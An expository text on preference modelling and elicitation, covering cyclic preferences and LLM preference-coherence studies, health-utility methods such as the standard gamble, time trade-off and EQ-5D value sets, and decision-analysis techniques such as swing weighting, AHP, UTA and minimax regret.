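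Sorting by Borda score, the sum of an alternative's votes against the others, is much faster. B gets 40 + 80 = 120 votes, A gets 60 + 45 = 105, and C gets 20 + 55 = 75. B now comes first, although most tasters prefer A to B. Bradley–Terry utilities give the same order here, because every pair has the same number of comparisons and the fitted model must reproduce each wine's total wins. The model predicts that 55% of tasters prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

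A program can also keep the cycle. This requires a model of comparisons that does not reduce each alternative to one number. Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed such a *general preference model* for language models in 2024. It represents each answer by a list of numbers and calculates the comparison from both lists. In the simplest case, answers y and z have two numbers each, and the model's score for y over z is

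s(y, z) = y₁z₂ − y₂z₁.

Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the score, so the model's predictions for a pair are consistent in either order. Preferences among three answers can still form a cycle. Suppose A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The score is 0.87 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, and the logistic curve converts each score into a probability of about 70%.

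A cyclic model does not identify a best answer, so training needs a different goal. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed one in 2023, called *Nash learning from human feedback*. They train the language model towards a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats more than half the time. For the three wines, this means serving A with probability 2/3, C with probability 2/9 and B with probability 1/9. A wine drawn from this distribution wins, on average, exactly half the votes against any of the three.

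B has the most votes in total but the smallest probability, and C has the fewest votes but twice B's probability, because C is the only wine that beats A. A restaurant that wants to avoid disappointing guests would be unlikely to want this result. It suits language models better, since they already draw their answers at random. But if the cycle comes from disagreement between people, it may be better to learn their preferences separately than to learn the cycle.

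### The choices of language models

Mazeika and colleagues tested language models for cyclic preferences using 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. A fitted utility function also predicted new choices more accurately for larger models.

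Forced-choice questions make it hard to judge whether a model's preferences are complete. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first. In either order, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the model expresses indifference by always picking the first option, and they averaged the two orders, which made the utilities fit better. But the model would give the same answers if its preferences were incomplete, meaning that it neither preferred one option nor was indifferent between them. Offering $3,100 would be a better test, because a small improvement should lead an indifferent model to choose the money but may not settle the choice if its preferences are incomplete.

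Averaging can also create an order that was not there. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. The acts violated seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, at six levels of severity, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders. This gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, a single ranking matched the more probable answer for every pair, but in only eight did the matching answer have a probability of at least 90% for every pair. The mixture model fitted 13 sets.

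Thirty-six out of 60 is far more than chance would produce, since random majorities among seven alternatives form a ranking only about once in 400 cases. But the rankings were unstable. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, the violation Grok had judged worst dropped to sixth of seven. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models passed both the majority test and the mixture test, with nearly identical rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual ones. All five models answered without reasoning first.

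In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested whether models' choices remain consistent when an outcome gets better. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote a series of seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one. On average, this held for only 59.5% of the series, although the models put the versions in the right order 97% of the time when comparing them directly. Letting the models reason first raised the figure from 41% to 59% for GPT-5.4 and from 54% to 74% for GPT-5.4 Mini, the smaller but more consistent model.

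The 59.5% figure understates how coherent the models were. With 20 trials per comparison, a single answer could make a whole series fail. The best-fitting curve that never falls explained 93% of the variation on average, so most choices followed the intended order.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models comply better with completeness, transitivity and the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when they reason before answering. The link between capability and coherence is less certain. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reproduces the link with choices between realistic tasks, whereas *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) finds meaningful coherence in only five of 48 combinations of a model and a type of trade-off.

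Preferences can be consistently ordered even when the amounts attached to them are inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a customer and asked for dollar values on the customer's behalf. If a model's answers are that the customer would pay at most $300 for one hotel room and $250 for another, it should also answer that, starting from equal prices, the second room would need to be $50 cheaper to be equally attractive. The answers often disagreed. Even the best-fitting utility function typically differed from them by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotel rooms. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers. The study did not test people, whose answers about money also depend on how the question is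 asked.

Coherent choices may also have little influence on what a model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94% of new choices of the same kind. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome if the work won a competition. In 51% of comparisons, judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly, a rate indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try hard produced the better work 77% of the time.

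Inconsistent choices can still be costly if a model acts on them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chadwick and colleagues that turned language models' intransitive preferences into working money pumps. Andrews proposes penalising such inconsistencies during training, which requires no human labels, but warns that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible goals.

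## Standard methods of asking people for their preferences

*Preference elicitation* means asking a person questions to build a model of their preferences. Simple comparisons are enough to rank options, but many decisions need numbers in a particular unit. A health service choosing between a drug that prolongs life and an operation that relieves pain has to know how much pain relief is worth a year of life. The standard methods get such numbers by asking people how much certainty, lifespan or money they would give up, or how much of one attribute they would trade for another.

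### The standard gamble

The *standard gamble* turns von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction of utility into an interview. To value life with chronic back pain, for example, the interviewer describes two alternatives. One is to live with the pain for 20 years. The other is a treatment that gives 20 years of full health with probability p and otherwise kills the patient immediately. The interviewer varies p until the respondent finds the alternatives equally good. If full health has utility 1 and death has utility 0, and the respondent is indifferent at p = 0.85, the utility of living with the pain is

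0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.

Few people can name such a probability outright, so interviewers narrow the range from both ends. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, a study of patients' views on two cancer operations, interviewers started with a 100% chance of perfect health, then a 0% chance, and kept alternating between high and low values.

The calculation assumes that respondents maximise expected utility. Anyone who makes the Allais choices does not, and the method will misstate that person's utilities.

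### The time trade-off

The *time trade-off* replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* credits it to Torrance and colleagues, who wanted something simpler to administer. The respondent compares ten years in the health state, followed by death, with t years in full health, and the interviewer varies t until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, then 10u = 7 × 1, so the state's utility u is 0.7.

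The time trade-off calculation assumes that every year counts equally. If a respondent discounts the future at 5% a year, seven healthy years are worth 75% as much to them as ten, so the state's utility should be 0.75 rather than 0.7. The calculation also assumes that a state's utility does not depend on how long it lasts. If someone could tolerate severe nausea for a month but not for ten years, no single utility describes that state for them.

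According to *The time horizon matters*, ten years is the most common duration, probably because an influential British study used it. Other details vary more. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, found no consensus on the best form of the task and warned that values from different versions are not comparable.

### Rating scales

A *rating scale* is much easier to use. In the study of cancer operations, patients put a cross on a 100-millimetre line that ran from "worst imaginable health" to "perfect health". Respondents may not place death at the bottom of the line, so analysts who want the usual scale also ask them where death belongs. If a respondent puts death at 20 and back pain at 60, the rescaled value of back pain is (60 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.5.

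Respondents give up nothing when they mark the line, so the distances on it aren't tied to any choice. People also tend to spread their marks along the line, so a state's score depends on the other states they rate. The scores are often lower than standard gamble scores, as *Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy* found for every scenario it tested.

Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 articles published between 1966 and 1999. The time trade-off accounted for 40% of the measurements, rating scales for 31% and the standard gamble for 29%.

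### Why the standard gamble gives higher values

The standard gamble usually gives higher values than the time trade-off for the same health state. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured the difference in 97 Dutch students, who imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. The last two columns of the table show the values corrected for three psychological effects.

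| Health state | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with mobility and usual activities | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Moderate problems with mobility, slight problems with usual activities, slight pain | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Moderate problems with mobility and usual activities, slight problems with self-care, severe pain | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

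The correction comes from *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses extra weight, and distort probabilities. Lipman and colleagues take the impaired health state as the reference point. If its utility is u, the gamble offers a gain of 1 − u with probability p and a loss of u with probability 1 − p. If losses count λ times as much as gains, a respondent is indifferent when p(1 − u) = λ(1 − p)u, which gives

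u = p / (p + λ(1 − p)).

The median λ among the students was 2. With that value, an answer of 0.85 implies a utility of only 0.74.

In the time trade-off, a respondent who accepts seven healthy years in place of ten impaired ones gains 1 − u in each of seven years and loses u in each of three. The formula is therefore the same as for the standard gamble, with 7/10 in place of p, and correcting for loss aversion lowers the utility from 0.7 to 0.54. Since loss aversion inflates the utilities from both methods in the same way, it cannot explain why they differ. When Lipman and colleagues corrected for it alone, the values for the mildest state still differed, at 0.54 and 0.63.

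Probability weighting affects only the standard gamble. The students tended to underweight large probabilities and overweight small ones, so they demanded a higher chance of full health before they would accept a small risk of death. Correcting for this alone lowered the mildest state's value from 0.75 to 0.64. How people value time affects only the time trade-off. Correcting for it also lowered the values, because the students cared less about each further year lost. This is the opposite of what simple discounting would predict.

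With all three corrections, the remaining differences between the methods were not statistically significant, but only when Lipman and colleagues used each student's measured responses directly. When they fitted standard curves to the responses instead, gaps of about 0.1 remained. The correction also depends on the choice of reference point, and 29 of the 97 students valued at least one state below another that was worse or no better in every respect. Agreement between two methods does not show that either is right, and the corrected values are hard to believe. A value of 0.49 means that a person would give up more than half of their remaining life to avoid slight problems with mobility and everyday activities, a state whose official Dutch value is 0.88.

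The gap varies between studies. *A comparison of individual and collective decision making* found an average gap of only 0.03, though it was larger for more severe states. Neither practice nor deciding in a group reduced it.

### How countries value health

Health services use these utilities to calculate *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs) by multiplying the years a person spends in each health state by the utility of that state. Ten years at a utility of 0.7 make seven QALYs. Many countries describe health states with the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each of these has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states. A national *value set* assigns a utility to each state.

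*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) describes the new British value set, which is based on 1,200 interviews about 102 of the states and a statistical model that estimated values for the rest. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether treatments are good value for the health service in England, has required these values in its standard analyses since 27 August 2026. Until then, NICE used preferences collected in the early 1990s. It argued that the population, medicine and public awareness of health had all changed since. The new values give more relative weight to anxiety and depression than the old ones did.

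The interviews used the *composite time trade-off*, which can also value states that people consider worse than death. No number of healthy years is as bad as ten years in such a state, because even zero is better. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method therefore adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. If a respondent considers this whole life as good as six healthy years, then 10 + 10u = 6, so u = −0.4. The lowest possible answer is −1, when the respondent would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones. The model treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower".

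Even in a careful interview, people may answer in round numbers. In an English study published in 2018, answers clustered at 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, and some respondents valued worse health states above better ones. That study combined the time trade-off with questions about which of two health states is better. Critics objected to how it modelled the combination, and the new British study used the time trade-off alone. Studies in other countries still combine the two kinds of question, including *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria* and *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago*.

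The choice of value set matters most for very sick people. Cheng and colleagues scored the same 7,169 survey responses with both the English and the new British values. The averages were almost identical, at 0.885 and 0.891. But among people who rated their health as very bad, the English values averaged 0.31 and the British ones 0.24, mainly because the two sets give pain different weights. Cheng and colleagues point out that no external standard shows which set is more accurate, since the studies behind them differed in their samples, questions and statistical models.

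### Additive value functions

A value set makes 3,125 states manageable by subtracting a fixed amount for each problem and adding up the subtractions. The same idea works for any alternative with several attributes. An *additive value function* has the form

U(a) = u₁(a₁) + u₂(a₂) + … + uₙ(aₙ),

where a₁ to aₙ are the attributes of alternative a, such as the rent, size and commuting time of a flat. In the simplest version, a weighted sum, each term is an attribute multiplied by a constant.

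The additive formula requires *preferential independence*. If two flats differ only in rent and commuting time, the preference between them must not depend on the size they share. A diner who wants red wine with meat and white with fish violates this kind of condition. An additive function gives each wine a single number regardless of the food, so u(red) cannot be greater than u(white) for meat dinners and smaller for fish dinners. With three or more attributes, an additive function exists if every group of attributes is preferentially independent and some technical conditions hold. With two attributes, a further condition is necessary. In 1966, *A Note on Recent Developments in Additive Utility Theories for Multiple-Factor Situations* collected results of this kind so that analysts could test whether an additive formula was justified in a given case.

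Representing choices under risk with an additive function requires stronger assumptions than representing choices between known options. Suppose one coin toss gives either a cheap flat near work or an expensive one far away, and another gives either a cheap flat far away or an expensive one near work. Both tosses offer the same chance of a low rent and the same chance of a short commute, so if an additive function gives a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, they must be indifferent between the tosses. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the flat that is both expensive and far away will prefer the second toss, even if their choices between known flats fit an additive function.

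Estimating the function is harder than writing it down. Fishburn's *Methods of Estimating Additive Utilities* (1967) lists 24 ways to do it. Hüllermeier and Słowiński take this number as proof that asking for the parameters directly is difficult, although the list is long partly because it covers decisions both with and without risk. They attribute the difficulty to the weights in a weighted sum, which are rates of exchange between attributes and must hold across the whole range. A person choosing a flat, for example, would need to know how much extra rent it is worth to cut ten minutes from the commute, and give the same answer for a 60-minute commute as for a 20-minute one. An analyst can avoid these questions by inferring the weights from a few overall judgments of flats, or can ask about the weights in a way that makes their meaning clear.

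### Swing weighting

*Swing weighting* does this by asking about specific improvements. Suppose the available flats have rents from €800 to €1,200 a month, commutes from 10 to 60 minutes, and sizes from 40 to 60 square metres. The analyst asks the client to imagine a flat that is worst in every respect and to choose the attribute they would most like to change from worst to best. The client picks the commute, which gets 100 points. The client then judges the improvement in rent to be worth 60 points and the improvement in size to be worth 40. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.5 for the commute, 0.3 for rent and 0.2 for size.

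The analyst also needs a scale from 0 to 1 for each attribute. If all three scales are linear, a flat with a rent of €800, a 60-minute commute and 60 square metres has a value of 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.5. A flat with a rent of €1,000, a 20-minute commute and 45 square metres has a value of 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.6, so it ranks higher.

These weights imply that a minute of commuting time is worth 0.5/50 = 0.01 and a euro of monthly rent is worth 0.3/400 = 0.00075, so saving a minute on the commute is worth about €13 a month. If the client finds this absurd, they can revise their points.

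The question "How important is rent?" has no definite answer, because it leaves out the range of rents. If the cheapest flat cost €1,000 instead of €800, the possible saving would be half as large and should get 30 points instead of 60. In experiments published in 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people adjust their weights far too little when the range changes. Swing weighting helps by making the range explicit, but it does not guarantee that people take it into account. Weights also depend on how the analyst divides up the attributes. People tend to give "travel time" and "reliability" more weight in total than they would give to a single attribute called "commute".

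### The analytic hierarchy process

In the 1970s the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the *analytic hierarchy process*, which builds everything from pairwise comparisons. It has three steps:

1. The client compares the criteria in pairs and says how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important).
2. For each criterion, the client compares the alternatives in pairs on the same scale.
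3. The method converts each set of comparisons into priorities that add up to 1, and gives each alternative the weighted sum of its priorities.

Suppose the client calls the commute three times as important as rent, rent twice as important as size, and the commute five times as important as size. The first two answers imply that the last should be six. Saaty resolved such conflicts by putting the ratios into a matrix and using its principal eigenvector as the weights. With three items, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of each item's ratios, including a 1 for its comparison with itself. The commute gets ∛(1 × 3 × 5) = 2.47, rent gets ∛(⅓ × 1 × 2) = 0.87, and size gets ∛(⅕ × ½ × 1) = 0.46. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. The method also compares the inconsistency of the answers with that of random answers. Here the ratio is below 1%, and Saaty advised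 clients to reconsider their answers if it is above 10%.

Each question is simple, but there can be many. With eight flats and five criteria, a person must make 28 comparisons of flats for each of the five criteria and 10 comparisons of the criteria themselves, or 150 in total.

The main objection to the analytic hierarchy process is *rank reversal*, which Valerie Belton and Tony Gear demonstrated in 1983. Suppose price and location are equally important. Flat B is four times as good as flat A on price, and A is three times as good as B on location. A's score is (1/5 + 3/4)/2 = 0.475 and B's is (4/5 + 1/4)/2 = 0.525, so B wins. Then a flat identical to B comes on the market. The priorities on price become 1/9 for A and 4/9 for each copy of B, and those on location become 3/5 and 1/5. A now scores 0.36 and each copy of B scores 0.32, so A wins, even though neither A nor B has changed.

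Saaty replied that such reversals can be reasonable, because people sometimes value an item less once it is no longer unique. That may be true of a hat, but an identical flat next door gives the client no reason to change their mind about B. If rarity matters to the client, it can be a separate criterion.

Another reply is to divide the priorities for each criterion by the highest one, as Belton and Gear proposed, instead of making them add up to 1. Saaty later accepted a version of this, the "ideal mode". B then scores (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67 and A scores (1/4 + 1)/2 = 0.63, and adding copies of either flat does not change these scores. But a new flat that beats the others on one criterion can still reverse the order. If flat C is twice as good as B on price and equal to it on location, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.42. The underlying problem is that "equally important" leaves unspecified which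 difference in price matters as much as which difference in location, so the meaning of the weights changes whenever the set of alternatives does. Swing weights avoid this as long as the analyst fixes the ranges in advance or asks for the weights again when the ranges change.

### Conjoint analysis and discrete choice experiments

In the multi-attribute methods described so far, people answer questions about one attribute or criterion at a time. In *conjoint analysis*, which market researchers took up in the 1970s, people instead evaluate complete products, and analysts infer the value of each attribute from their responses. In the original form, respondents rate or rank the products, and a regression estimates how much each feature adds to a product's value. In a *discrete choice experiment*, also called choice-based conjoint analysis, they choose one product from a small set, as they would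 in a shop.

The researcher first chooses the attributes and their levels. If hotel rooms can have four prices, three distances from the centre, breakfast or not, and free cancellation or not, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible rooms and 1,128 pairs. Each respondent sees perhaps a dozen pairs. A good design varies the attributes independently, because if every room with breakfast were also more expensive, the researcher could not separate the two effects. It also leaves out pairs in which one room is better in every respect, since the answers would provide almost no information. If real customers can decide not to book, respondents need the option of choosing neither room.

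The researcher then fits a logit model by maximum likelihood. Suppose the coefficient is 0.4 for breakfast and −0.02 for each euro of the price. A room with breakfast for €100 has a utility 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 higher than the same room without breakfast for €90, so the model predicts that 55% of people would choose it. If the difference in price were €20, the utilities would be equal. The *willingness to pay* for breakfast is therefore

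0.4 / 0.02 = €20.

The noise cancels out of the ratio, as in McFadden's model of commuting, but errors in the price coefficient do not. Respondents do not have to pay, so some may ignore the price. If that reduced the price coefficient to 0.01, breakfast would seem to be worth €40.

Differences between people also complicate the ratio. Suppose breakfast has a coefficient of 0.4 for everyone, but the price coefficient is 0.01 for half the guests and 0.04 for the other half. The two groups would pay €40 and €10 for breakfast, an average of €25, but dividing 0.4 by the average price coefficient gives €16.

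In health, a choice experiment can ask which of two states is better, but the answers do not show where death lies on the scale. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) require a scale with death at 0 and full health at 1, so many national valuations combine such questions with the time trade-off. Another solution is to include length of life as an attribute.

### Do stated choices predict real ones?

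People do not always act as they say they would. In 2018 Matthew Quaife and colleagues pooled the few studies that had compared people's answers in choice experiments about health with what they later did. Models based on the answers correctly predicted the behaviour of 88% of those who took up an option, such as a vaccine or a test, but only 34% of those who did not. The area under the ROC curve was 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. Choice experiments therefore seem to overestimate how many people will act, although they may still show which version of a service people would like best.

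Statements about money show a similar bias. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies that had used the same method to obtain both hypothetical and real payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, so people typically said they would pay about a third more than they did. The mean ratio was much higher because a few studies found very large differences.

In 1996, however, Richard Carson and colleagues examined 83 studies of goods such as parks and clean air, and found that stated values were on average 11% lower than values estimated from behaviour, such as how far people travelled to visit a park. The estimates from behaviour also rest on assumptions, for instance about the cost of travel time, so this is a weaker test than comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay.

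### The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure

One way to reduce such errors is to make the answers count. A researcher can announce that one of a respondent's choices, picked at random, will be carried out. To get an exact value rather than a choice, economists use a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. Its steps for buying a mug are:

1. The respondent states the highest price they would pay.
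2. The researcher draws a price at random.
3. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated one, the respondent buys the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale.

Telling the truth is optimal because the stated value determines only whether the respondent buys, not what they pay. Suppose the mug is worth €6 to them. Stating €7 changes the result only if the drawn price is between €6 and €7, and then they pay more than the mug is worth to them. Stating €5 changes the result only if the price is between €5 and €6, and then they miss the chance to buy the mug for less than it is worth to them. Stating €6 is therefore at least as good as any other answer, whatever the price. In an ordinary negotiation, a buyer gains by understating their value.

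The incentive to be accurate is weak near the true value. If every price from €0 to €10 is equally likely, stating a value that is off by €1 changes the outcome one time in ten, and then costs 50 cents on average, so the expected loss is 5 cents. In general, an error of d euros has an expected cost of d²/20 euros, so even a €2 error costs only 20 cents on average.

Many people also misunderstand the procedure. In 2014 Timothy Cason and Charles Plott reported an experiment in which people named a selling price for a card that the experimenters would buy back for $2 if it didn't sell. They should have asked for $2, but only about one in six came within five cents of it on the first attempt. Some seemed to think they were in an ordinary auction. If people make such mistakes when the value is printed on the card, the price they name for a mug may not be what it is worth to them either.

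The argument that truthful answers are optimal applies to goods whose value is certain. When the item for sale is a lottery, the random price makes the procedure a compound lottery, and truthful answers are guaranteed to be optimal only if the respondent satisfies the independence axiom. This matters for the experiments on preference reversals, many of which used the procedure to price gambles. The procedure cannot be used for health states, because nobody can sell a respondent ten years without back pain, so national valuations have to rely on hypothetical questions.

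| Method | Question | Scale obtained | Burden | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | What chance of full health, with death otherwise, is as good as this state? | Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, with death at 0 and full health at 1 | High, because it involves probabilities and imagining death | Loss aversion and probability weighting usually raise values |
| Time trade-off | How many healthy years are as good as ten years in this state? | Cardinal utility with the same end points, if all years count equally | Fairly high, and often needs an interviewer | Loss aversion raises values, discounting lowers them, and answers cluster at round numbers |
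| Rating scale | Where on this line does the state belong? | A score whose intervals have meaning only by assumption | Low | Scores depend on the other states rated |
| Swing weighting | How much is each improvement from worst to best worth? | Weights for an additive value function, valid for the stated ranges | Moderate | People respond too little to ranges, and splitting an attribute raises its weight |
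| Analytic hierarchy process | How many times as good, or as important, is this one? | Priorities that add up to 1 | High when there are many alternatives | Adding an alternative can reverse the order of the others |
| Discrete choice experiment | Which of these would you choose? | Logit utilities, and amounts of money if price is an attribute | Low per question, but needs many answers | Overestimates how many people will act, and often what they will pay |
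| Becker–DeGroot–Marschak | What is the most you would pay, if chance sets the price? | Amount of money | One short answer, but difficult instructions | Misunderstanding, and little penalty for small errors |

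## Inferring utilities from a few answers and choosing the next question

The analytic hierarchy process can require 150 comparisons, and few people will make that many. But after a handful of answers, many utility functions still fit, so the analyst has to work out which conclusions the answers already support and which question to ask next.

### UTA

*UTA*, short for the French *utilités additives*, fits an additive value function to overall judgments. Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos published it in 1982. The client compares a few familiar alternatives, and a *linear programme* looks for a function that reproduces the comparisons. (A linear programme makes a weighted sum of unknown numbers as large or as small as possible, subject to linear constraints.)

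Suppose flats cost between €800 and €1,200 a month and have commutes of 20 to 60 minutes. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the range of each attribute into intervals. With one break in the middle, rent improves from €1,200 to €1,000 and then to €800, and the commute from 60 minutes to 40 and then to 20.
2. Let r₁ and r₂ be the value gained on the two steps in rent, and c₁ and c₂ the value gained on the two steps in commuting time. None of them may be negative, and together they must add up to 1.
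3. Write the value of each flat in terms of these unknowns, using a straight line within each interval. A flat with a rent of €900 and a 40-minute commute has the value r₁ + r₂/2 + c₁.
4. Turn each comparison into a constraint. If the client prefers flat A to flat B, then U(A) must exceed U(B) by at least a small amount, such as 0.01.
5. Allow an error in the value of each flat, and minimise the sum of the absolute errors.

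If the sum is zero, the function reproduces every answer. Otherwise, no additive function with these intervals can reproduce them all. Hüllermeier and Słowiński list three ways to continue: the client can revise some answers, or the analyst can either accept the errors or switch to a model in which attributes interact.

Suppose the client prefers flat A (€1,000, 40 minutes) to both flat B (€800, 60 minutes) and flat C (€1,200, 20 minutes). The first answer implies that c₁ > r₂, and the second that r₁ > c₂. No weighted sum of rent and commuting time fits both answers, because A lies halfway between B and C and would score the average of the two. UTA can fit them because it lets the first step on each attribute be worth more than the second.

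But it can fit them in very different ways. One solution is r₁ = 0.99 and c₁ = 0.01, with r₂ and c₂ both zero, which makes the commute almost irrelevant. Swapping the values of r₁ and c₁ fits equally well but makes the rent almost irrelevant. Common algorithms for linear programmes return such extreme solutions because they search the corners of the set of possible solutions.

The loss function affects which solution the method returns. Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *On the choice of loss function in preference disaggregation*, studied UTADIS, a version of UTA in which the client sorts examples into ordered categories. With 20 universities from the QS ranking as examples, minimising squared errors was on average 2.4 percentage points more accurate than minimising absolute errors. But squaring gives large errors much more influence, and when 10% of the examples were at least two categories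 away from the right one, it was up to 9.2 points less accurate than using absolute errors. On the QS data, keeping absolute errors but choosing a central solution instead of a corner was about as accurate as squaring. After tuning, a method that fits a probability for each category was significantly more accurate than squaring in 31 of 41 cases and less accurate in one.

People may also ignore some attributes. In *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025) add a yes-or-no variable for whether each attribute is used, and penalise functions that use many attributes or bend sharply. In the example, both attributes are necessary, because leaving out the commute would require r₂ to be less than zero. With more attributes and few answers, several small sets of attributes may fit the answers, and the smallest may not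 be the one the client had in mind.

### Robust ordinal regression

*Robust ordinal regression*, which Salvatore Greco and colleagues introduced in 2008, keeps all the functions that fit the answers. One alternative is *necessarily* at least as good as another if every fitting function gives it at least as much value, and *possibly* at least as good if at least one does. A linear programme can test whether A is necessarily at least as good as B by checking that no fitting function gives B more value.

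In the example, a flat at €1,000 with a 50-minute commute is worth r₁ + c₁/2, and one at €900 with a 60-minute commute is worth r₁ + r₂/2. Since c₁ > r₂, the first is necessarily better, although the client compared neither. It is still unknown whether a flat at €800 with a 60-minute commute is better than one at €1,200 with a 40-minute commute, because r₁ + r₂ may be larger or smaller than c₁.

The first conclusion depends on the assumption that utility follows a straight line between the breaks. Greco and colleagues' version allows any function that never falls as an attribute improves. Nearly all the benefit of cutting the commute from 60 minutes to 40 could then come from the cut from 50 to 40, so the order of these two flats would also be undetermined. Weaker assumptions give fewer necessary conclusions, but the ones that remain are less likely to be wrong.

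Each new answer that is consistent with the earlier ones rules out some utility functions, so the list of necessary preferences can only grow. The decision maker sees the consequences of each answer and may revise it. *Robust Ordinal Regression in Preference Learning and Ranking* (Corrente, Greco and colleagues, 2013) describes this as mutual learning by the model and the decision maker.

For pairs that the client's answers leave undecided, an analyst can randomly sample utility functions that fit those answers and count how many favour each option. If all values of r₁, r₂, c₁ and c₂ that fit are equally likely, the €800 flat beats the €1,200 flat in two thirds of cases. This fraction is the probability that the client prefers the €800 flat only if the client's own function is equally likely to be any of those that fit. A different choice of intervals would change the fraction.

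Comparisons alone leave infinitely many functions possible, but *matching questions* can identify a single one if the breaks are known and the answers contain no errors. Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*: if an electric car with a range of 200 km costs €30,000, what price would make one with a range of 400 km equally attractive? If both cars fall within the same interval of each attribute, the answer gives the rate at which the person trades range for money. They prove that finitely many such questions can even identify the functions of two people who answer anonymously. Each question produces two answers, such as €34,000 and €43,000, and questions that span neighbouring intervals show which rates belong to the same person.

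### Minimax regret

The analyst can recommend an option without knowing the whole utility function. Suppose an option's utility is w times its first attribute plus (1 − w) times its second, where w is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The options are X (0.9, 0.2), Y (0.5, 0.6) and Z (0.1, 0.9).

The *regret* of an option is the utility of the best option minus its own. Its *maximum regret* is the largest regret it could have under any utility function that fits the answers so far. Here the maximum occurs at w = 0 or w = 1.

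| Option | Utility if w = 0 | Utility if w = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The *minimax regret* rule recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is Y. If a possible loss of 0.4 is too large, the analyst asks another question. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a rule for choosing that question, which focuses on the recommended option and the rival that could beat it by the most. Here the rival is X, so the question is "X or Y?".

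X is at least as good as Y when 0.2 + 0.7w ≥ 0.6 − 0.1w, which means w ≥ 0.5. If the client answers X, X is the best option for every remaining w, and its maximum regret is zero. If the client answers Y, then w ≤ 0.5, and the maximum regrets of X, Y and Z are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.05. Z is now the recommendation, although the client chose Y over X. Either answer reduces the maximum regret of the recommended option from 0.4 to at most 0.05.

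The rule for choosing questions is a heuristic and does not always find the best question. After the question "X or Z?", the maximum regret would be below 0.03 whatever the answer, because each answer leaves only a narrow range of w in which Y is slightly better than the recommended option.

The interview can stop before the analyst knows w precisely. The procedure in *RIGA* (2023) asks questions until the minimax regret falls below a chosen tolerance, and a tolerance of zero guarantees the best option. *UCP-Networks* (2013) also accounts for the burden of questions on the user, and describes minimax regret as reasonable when nobody knows how likely the different utility functions are.

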